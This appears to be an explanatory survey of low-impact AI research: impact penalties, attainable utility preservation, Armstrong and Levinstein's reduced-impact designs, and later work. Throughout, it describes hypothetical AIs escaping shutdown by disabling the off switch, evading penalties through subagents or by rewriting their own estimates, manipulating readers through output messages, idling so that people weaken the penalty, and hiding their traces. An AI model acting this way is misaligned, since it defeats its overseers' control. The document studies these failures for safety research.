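
Penalising gains in ability as well as losses can discourage an agent from escaping shutdown. An agent that is about to be shut down can achieve nothing afterwards, so escaping increases its attainable utilities, and a penalty on losses alone would allow it. Krakovna and colleagues confirmed this in a gridworld with the inaction baseline. Under both measures, agents penalised only for losses disabled the off switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone. They add that penalising every change can also hinder desirable ones.

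Turner (2018), in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, explains why he gave up measuring effects on the world. An agent penalized for every effect has a reason to stop other people from causing any, while an agent penalized only for its own effects has a reason to get other people to cause harmful ones for it. He concludes that "impact isn't about a list of variables." In his view, people care about an event because it changes their ability to get what they want, and he uses the agent's own ability as a stand-in for theirs.

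### Power that the AI never uses

The importance measure resembles attainable utility preservation, since both test the AI's effects against many utility functions. The main difference is that the importance measure uses the score one expects, while attainable utility preservation uses the score one could get. Turner compares this to the difference between the dollars he has and the additional dollars he could get within a year if he acted optimally.

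Suppose an AI obtains the passwords to every bank account in the world but will never use them. One of the utility functions measures a particular hospital's wealth. The hospital expects the same budget whether the AI is on or off, so the importance of X hardly changes. But the AI could now make the hospital richer than any country, so the attainable utility for that function rises enormously.

The reverse also happens. If an AI burns a painting that it could easily repaint perfectly, its ability to bring about a world with the painting barely changes, but the expected score of anyone who loves the painting falls at once unless the AI is going to repaint it.

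The passwords are the more worrying case for a powerful system. The importance measure relies on the AI's forecast of its own behaviour, but that forecast could be wrong, or someone could later give the AI another goal. Attainable utility preservation penalises the AI as soon as it gains the power.

The two measures also combine changes differently. Importance takes the largest change over all the utility functions, so if one function in a thousand changes by 1 and the others don't change, the penalty is 1, while an average would be 0.001. Importance also compares the AI's entire operation with a single event, the blocked signal, whereas attainable utility preservation compares every action with doing nothing at that moment.

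The resemblance does not show that one idea came from the other. Turner and colleagues cite Armstrong and Levinstein for minimising change to "state features", a description that fits the twenty billion questions, and Krakovna and colleagues cite them for the baseline. The acknowledged link is between the two later measures, since Krakovna's group says attainable utility builds on the first version of relative reachability.

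### Building a second agent

Armstrong found a way around the newer measures. In *Appendix* (2020) he concedes that his own measures worked only in narrow circumstances and needed tricks to produce anything useful, and he calls attainable utility more promising. He then describes a robot in a long corridor with a blue button at the far end. Pressing the button earns the task reward, whichever robot does it. Alcoves along the corridor give any robot that enters them the power to teleport. The auxiliary reward is for standing on a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting, so the robot's attainable utility depends on its distance from the nearest alcove. To keep that utility constant, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from an alcove, and never gains the power to teleport.

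But the robot can also build a second robot from nearby materials, staying two moves from an alcove as it works. The first robot then does nothing for ever, which carries no penalty under the stepwise inaction baseline. The second robot walks into an alcove, learns to teleport and presses the blue button. The formula doesn't penalise the second robot's power, because it covers only what the *first* robot could achieve.

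Turner had argued in 2018 that creating a high-impact successor would be about as impactful as being one. Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) shows how an agent can create such a successor and avoid the penalty. The penalty depends on how well the first agent would score if it dropped its task and pursued the auxiliary goal. The first agent therefore programs the subagent to preserve that score if the switch happens, and otherwise to act without restriction. Since the first agent never switches to the auxiliary goal, the subagent can soon act without restriction.

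The original inaction baseline does better. A penalty on lost power still works there, but a penalty on gained power becomes weaker, because a ban on being *able* to do something turns into a ban on doing it. Armstrong compares this to keeping little cash in his pocket while carrying a bank card. He observes that attainable utility preservation then behaves much like the twenty billion questions, and he thinks the result is worse for attainable utility preservation than for relative reachability, whose purpose was to keep options open.

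The trick doesn't require a second agent. A robot that disables its own ability to turn can walk straight past a forbidden button, because it can no longer step onto the button.

This move does not get around the importance measure, because the expected scores given X include the effects of whatever a subagent later does. The measure still does not register unused power.

In the comments on *Appendix*, Turner accepted the problem and called the gap between an agent's measured and actual power the main open challenge for impact measures. Under Armstrong's later post, another commenter argued more broadly that a robust measure would need to include many details of the environment. For example, if Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, who is responsible depends on Carl's age and much else. Turner disagreed, saying that simple measures already scaled to complex environments.

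### Impact penalties in 2025 and 2026

That was still in dispute five years later. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) holds that impact measures apply only to fairly simple environments, such as gridworlds, because they require the agent's surroundings to be observable. Recent work keeps parts of the approach but changes what it measures.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes low impact one of five separate goals for an agent that should accept correction and shutdown. The others are deferring to humans, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a breach of the safety goals, and this requires a bounded task reward, as it did for Armstrong and Levinstein. For a single round of interaction, the impact penalty is

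average over i of |E_before(u_i) − E_after(u_i)|

where "before" and "after" are the agent's beliefs about the state of the world on either side of its action. Nayebi presents this as an extension of attainable utility preservation. But the formula contains no maximum over what the agent might do next, so an ability counts only if one of the u_i scores it directly, as one does for a working off switch. In form it is closer to importance, with an average in place of the maximum and one action in place of the switch. Nayebi cites Armstrong for earlier work on shutdown and credits the impact penalty to Turner's and Krakovna's groups.

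Nayebi proves that in this one-round game the best policy waits for the human and incurs no impact penalty. Another theorem bounds the probability of a safety violation over many rounds when agents can create other agents, the setting in which Armstrong's robot escaped. The bound assumes that the agent has learned all five goals accurately and plans nearly optimally.

A more direct descendant is the method in Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which cites Armstrong and Levinstein among earlier work on impact measures. The method keeps the form of a goal minus a scaled penalty and compares each action with a cautious default. It replaces attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers, which may be smaller language models or simple checks, and adjusts the penalty's weight as the agent works. An overseer can score a proposed action without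 a full model of the world, so the method runs on software-engineering tasks, which are much more complex than gridworlds, but the penalty covers only what the overseers notice.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) penalises a specific harm instead of change in general. Its language-model agents do favours for one another that can damage an absent team's work. Penalising harmful favours cut the rate of harm among favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%. Although it targeted a known harm, the penalty also made the agents somewhat less useful. They granted 70.5% of favours instead of 77.5%, and the success rate of those asking fell by the same amount.

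Other researchers working on language-model agents don't use a penalty. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most test for risky actions during evaluation, and some add outside guards that block actions that are hard to reverse. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, when the concern is harm to others. The paper's own method limits that harm first and lets the agent pursue its goal only within the limit, so the agent can't trade harm to others for progress on its goal.

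## Getting useful work from a low-impact AI

An AI that had no impact at all would be safe but useless, because the world would be the same with or without it. A few difficult tasks need very little impact. Naiff and Goel cite Yudkowsky's puzzle in which an AI must put two strawberries that are identical down to their cells on a plate and do nothing else. Making them would take technology that nobody has, yet two strawberries would barely change the world. But people mostly want powerful AI for tasks that would change it a great deal, such as curing diseases.

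### Turning down the penalty

The simplest remedy is to start with a scaling factor μ so large that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI acts. The hope is that the AI will do something modest first. A small example with three plans shows how this can fail:

| Plan | u | R | U at μ = 1.5 | U at μ = 1.4 | U at μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
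| Dangerous | 1 | 0.7 | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The safe plan beats doing nothing only when μ is below 1.25, and it beats the dangerous plan only when μ is above about 1.67, so the AI never chooses it. As μ falls below about 1.43, the AI switches directly from doing nothing to the dangerous plan, because that plan achieves more of the goal per unit of penalty than the safe plan does.

If the safe plan's penalty were 0.3, the AI would choose it for any μ between 1.25 and 1.67. But a designer who halved μ from 2 to 1 would skip that range. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that designers might lower μ a million times with no effect and then reach dangerous behaviour on the next step. In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, Armstrong had also worried that an AI might deliberately stay idle to get people to weaken the penalty.

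Armstrong and Levinstein consider another problem more serious. If people can see that the AI has achieved something, the news may affect economic policy or the development of AI. An AI that foresees this may have no low-impact way of achieving anything visible, however carefully the designers choose μ.

### Exempting the message

Designers usually know what benefit they want, so they can try to exempt it from the penalty. Armstrong's 2013 post *Reduced impact AI* describes a comet heading for Earth and a giant laser on the moon that could vaporise it. A superintelligent AI that is free to move around is supposed to send the coordinates for aiming the laser, then switch itself off and do nothing else.

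To allow this, the designers include the AI's message, O, on both sides of the comparison. For the twenty-billion-questions measure, the penalty becomes

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

The message can now change the world without adding to the penalty, R. R covers only what someone who already knew the message could still learn by finding out whether the AI was on. They could learn a great deal if the AI had also broken out and seized power, so the penalty would then be large.

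A little noise keeps the second probability defined, as it does for the signal that starts the AI. If the AI never starts, a noisy gas puts random characters on the output wire, with a tiny chance of producing the right coordinates.

The researcher Daniel Dewey noticed a flaw in this arrangement. Suppose the gas has a 1 in 10^20 chance of typing the right coordinates, and a stray cosmic ray has a 1 in 10^15 chance of starting the AI after the signal fails. Anyone who saw the right coordinates would then conclude, at odds of about 100,000 to 1, that the AI had been running, so the baseline meant to exclude the AI would include it. Armstrong's post avoids this by specifying that the message in the baseline comes from the gas. The 2015 formula omits that condition.

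Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the exemption leaves the message unsafe, since a superintelligent AI could use the message to manipulate whoever reads it. Restricting the message to coordinates helps, but a commenter on the 2013 post argued that for some problems, any range of answers wide enough to be useful also lets the AI pursue its goal through the message. Splitting the problem among several AIs might not help, since they could coordinate their answers. Armstrong described the design as one with no "back channels" rather than as a truly reduced-impact AI.

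### Conditioning on success

If the box outputs random characters when the AI is off, any coherent message reveals that the AI was on. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest giving the box a substitute writer, such as a chatbot or a human sworn to silence, who replies coherently if the AI never starts. But the AI can then minimise its impact by imitating the substitute perfectly, which would make it no more useful than a chatbot.

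Their solution is to condition on an announced success, A, instead of on the message. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and a random selector chooses one if the AI is off. If the chosen stock outperforms all the others, the designers announce that the advice was good. With the AI off, the chance of this is

P(A | ¬X) = 1/1000

The penalty compares the world given X and A with the world given ¬X and A. The world where the AI picked the winner must therefore resemble the world where a random pick happened to win. The designers profit and make the same announcement in both worlds, so neither the profit nor the announcement adds to the penalty. An AI that finds the winner half the time makes success 500 times as likely. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a "probability pump" because it raises the chance of something that could have happened anyway.

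Armstrong and Levinstein condition on the announcement because it is easier to define than getting rich. Making the announcement the AI's goal would be dangerous, because the AI could bring it about without giving good advice. They use it only to pick out successful worlds without the AI, which the world with the AI must then resemble.

The method works only if success is reasonably likely without the AI. A lucky stock pick is unremarkable, but a random message that cured cancer would be so improbable that the world containing it might be strange in other ways, so requiring the AI's world to resemble it would guarantee little. The AI can therefore give only the best advice that the substitute might have given. The penalty also covers only worlds in which the designers announce success, so it does not limit what the AI does after a stock tip fails.

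### Two AIs and an asteroid

In *High impact from low impact*, a forum post of April 2015, Armstrong wrote that the output channel "feels like cheating" and proposed dividing the task between two AIs. In his example, an asteroid is approaching Earth, and a laser can deflect it if given both an x-coordinate and a y-coordinate. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help, because saving the Earth would be a huge impact.

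In the paper's version, event X switches on one AI, which supplies the x-coordinate, and event Y switches on another, which supplies the y-coordinate. The designers require only conditional low impact, meaning that each AI must have a low impact assuming the other is off, and is indifferent to what happens if the other is on.

The x-AI therefore considers only worlds where the y-AI is off. In those worlds nobody has the correct y-coordinate, so the laser misses whatever the x-AI does. Sending the correct x-coordinate changes almost nothing, and the active goal rewards it, so the x-AI sends it. The y-AI reasons the same way about its own coordinate, so both coordinates arrive and the laser hits the asteroid. If each AI is independently on with probability 0.99, both are on with probability 0.98, and the designers can raise this by making the signals more reliable. An AI that tried to escape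 would still be penalized, since escaping would change the world even if the other AI were off.

A reader extended the trick to yes/no questions. The designers pick a second, unimportant question that people cannot answer and whose answer is equally likely to be yes or no. One AI reports whether the two questions have the same answer, and the other reports the answer to the second question. Each report alone is as uninformative as a coin toss, but together they answer the first question.

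Some commenters on *High impact from low impact* thought the scheme relied on fooling the AIs. It doesn't have to. Armstrong's post *Utility vs Probability* shows that changing an AI's utility function can have the same effect on its behaviour as changing its beliefs. Suppose the x-AI scores a constant c whenever the y-AI is on. The expected score of an action is then

P(Y) × c + P(¬Y) × E(U | ¬Y)

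The first term is the same for every action, so the second determines what the x-AI does, even if P(¬Y) is only 0.01. The x-AI can still assign a high probability to the y-AI being on. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proved a general version of this result for agents that cannot influence the event they ignore. If the x-AI could switch the y-AI on or off, it would have a reason to choose whichever state scored better.

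Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the method with a robot at a concert venue that gives wristbands to adults and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. Humans check 1% of the customers. The robot can earn about 0.99 points per customer if it gives everyone a wristband, but about 0.50 if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough. If its reward counts only in the cases that humans check, it gives wristbands only to people it believes are adults.

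The asteroid scheme has other weaknesses. One commenter on *High impact from low impact* pointed out that people might get the y-coordinate some other way. If the x-AI assigns a 30% chance to this happening with the y-AI off, sending the x-coordinate raises the Earth's chance of survival by up to 30 percentage points, which is not a low impact.

A related design has the same difficulty. The AI in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), which Armstrong co-wrote, answers questions but earns its reward only when a random event erases the answer before anyone reads it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that this removes the incentive to give self-fulfilling prophecies. But after an erasure, people must not ask a second such AI the same question. If they did, the first AI would predict a future in which they had read the second one's answer.

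Another commenter on *High impact from low impact* described a harm that the x-AI's penalty would miss because of the asteroid. The x-AI starts a Ponzi scheme to buy computing hardware, and recruits only people who won't withdraw their money before the asteroid hits. In the worlds that count towards its penalty, the asteroid arrives before the scheme collapses. In the real world the two AIs save the Earth, so the scheme goes on to collapse and the investors lose their money.

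Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, raised a more general objection under Armstrong's announcement of the paper. She argued that if the designers have a mathematical model of the laser and the asteroid, they can give the problem to a safe AI that only does mathematics. If the AI has to work out the physics for itself, aiming for the "correct x coordinate" could be dangerous, because it might influence the world in unintended ways. A reply in the thread said that the asteroid was only an example of how two uncoordinated AIs could minimise their impact. That answers the first half of the objection but not the second, because conditional low impact gives the x-AI no reason to avoid harms that occur only when both AIs are on.

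The scheme also fails if the AIs are robots that can see each other. Once the x-robot has seen the y-robot, only worlds in which the sighting was somehow false still matter to it. Armstrong and Levinstein expect its behaviour to become undefined as it looks for complicated explanations of what it saw.

Armstrong's post *The president didn't die* (2015) illustrates this problem with an AI that must assume the US president died on 1 April. The president is alive, so the AI has to believe in a vast conspiracy. If people show it evidence that would be physically impossible to fake, it concludes that the laws of physics are wrong. Dewey suggested letting the AI form accurate beliefs and changing only this fact before each prediction. But if the death would have led to a nuclear war, the AI might walk through an intact Paris, see an army barracks and start digging for its remains.

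### Extending the concept of low impact

Robots that can see each other need a concept of low impact that still works when both are on. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that each AI first form general concepts, such as "don't take over the world", assuming the other AI is off. It then uses these concepts to write the code for a robot that aims the laser.

The AI might extend low impact too far and refuse to send the correct coordinate, because it can see that sending it would now save the Earth. The designers could prevent that by conditioning on a successful deflection. A harder problem is that the AI could learn the wrong concept, such as "nothing happens if the other AI is off, and a nuclear war starts if it is on". That concept matches low impact in every case the AI was required to consider.

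Ordinary rules can fail in the same way. In *The president didn't die*, the vice president is a warmonger, and a well-behaved AI plans to launch a coup if he takes office. If the president is certain to die on 1 April, this plan is equivalent to planning a coup for 2 April. But if the president survives, only the conditional plan is harmless.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a similar problem in learning from examples. He called an object "grue" if someone has examined it by now and it is green, or if nobody has and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence seems to support two contradictory predictions about the rest.

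The two-part definition of "grue" is not a good reason to reject it, because, as Armstrong points out in *Green Emeralds, Grue Diamonds*, "green" also has a two-part definition if one starts from "grue" and its opposite, "bleen". In his version, a grue object is green at some times and blue at others. He imagines a planet with green suns that are always visible and a blue sun that rises and sets. Diamonds there change colour with the light, and "grue" is a useful everyday word. On Earth, people can usually find out an object's colour without knowing the time, but they need to know its colour and the time to tell whether it is currently grue.

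Armstrong turned this into a test in *Grue, Bleen, and natural categories*. In the asteroid case, let Z be the concept, Y the event that the other AI is on, and E the evidence that might turn up. The test calculates

variance over E of log[P(Y and Z | E) × P(¬Y and ¬Z | E) / (P(Y and ¬Z | E) × P(¬Y and Z | E))]

A natural concept should give a variance near zero. If Z is "there is a nuclear war", and war is independent of whether the other AI is on, the ratio inside the logarithm is always 1, so the variance is 0. If Z is instead "either there is a nuclear war or the other AI is on, but not both", evidence that lowers the chance of war from 50% to 10% raises the ratio from 1 to 81. The variance is therefore positive, and the test can identify the concept as artificial.

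A concept that is normal in nearly all cases and artificial in a few could still have low variance. Armstrong added a condition to exclude such mixtures but was unsure he had defined it correctly. He also warned in *Green Emeralds, Grue Diamonds* that a powerful AI could make an artificial concept natural by changing the world. It could smash clocks, hide objects in boxes and install "bleen detectors" everywhere, until people found it easier to tell whether something was bleen than whether it was blue.

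In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact* (2015), Armstrong tried to apply the test to the asteroid. The robot's goals had to use natural concepts whose probabilities changed by no more than a factor of 100 depending on whether the other AI was on. In this version, the laser reduced the odds of a collision only about tenfold, which was within the limit. But a commenter objected that a hundredfold increase in the probability of nuclear war was not safe, and a reply conceded that this "might be the fatal flaw". One suggestion in the thread was to lower the limit to 2 and make an exception for the asteroid by conditioning on an announcement that it had missed.

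Armstrong was still working on extending concepts in 2022, when the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* discussed how an AI that can recognise hot dogs should classify a new combination of sausage and bread.

### Known issues

Armstrong and Levinstein admit that a powerful AI may find loopholes that people have missed, but they expect further analysis to reduce this risk. A commenter on the 2013 post had already suggested that an AI could pass the post's fifty-year test for traces of its activity by running amok for 49 years and spending the last year putting everything back. The reply was that the AI would also have to hide the light that had already left the Earth, and then hide whatever it had used to do so.

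The AI calculates the penalty R from its own probability estimates, so it could change what the penalty measures by modifying the part of itself that makes those estimates. A commenter on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* described an extreme case: the AI makes its probability module return zero for everything, so every difference between probabilities is also zero and the AI can optimise the universe without penalty. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI committed to low impact should want its future versions to share that commitment, but they do not find this fully reassuring. A careless definition might still let the AI change the penalty indirectly, for instance by altering how it processes information before estimating probabilities.

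In the 2013 post, Armstrong had suggested defining the probabilities in R as the output of one specified piece of code, so that the AI could not change the penalty by rewriting its own module. But the specified code would not improve as the AI did. If the AI learned to predict hurricanes and the specified code could not, the AI could deliberately cause one without increasing R.

More generally, Armstrong and Levinstein argue that an agent whose goal is not a proper utility function will tend to change that goal if it can. They wrote that Armstrong intended to study in later papers what such unstable goals become, but no full analysis seems to have appeared. The closest published work may be a short passage by Armstrong and O'Rourke about an agent that receives a one-off reward to make it indifferent to a change in its reward function. The agent has no reason to preserve the rule that grants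 this reward, because it would neither gain nor lose by deleting it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest adjusting the reward slightly to make the rule more stable.

Many AIs could have a large impact together even if each has a low impact alone. Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to the existence and output of the others. This removes the incentive to cooperate on something dangerous, but it doesn't stop small effects from adding up. If a thousand AIs each take 0.1% of a reservoir's water, they will empty it even if they are indifferent to one another. The asteroid scheme relies on two mutually indifferent AIs having a large combined effect.

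They describe indifference as a patch for one problem and say it would be very useful to prove that no other problems remain. Without such a proof, they warn, people stop patching an idea when they run out of objections, which may be before it is safe.
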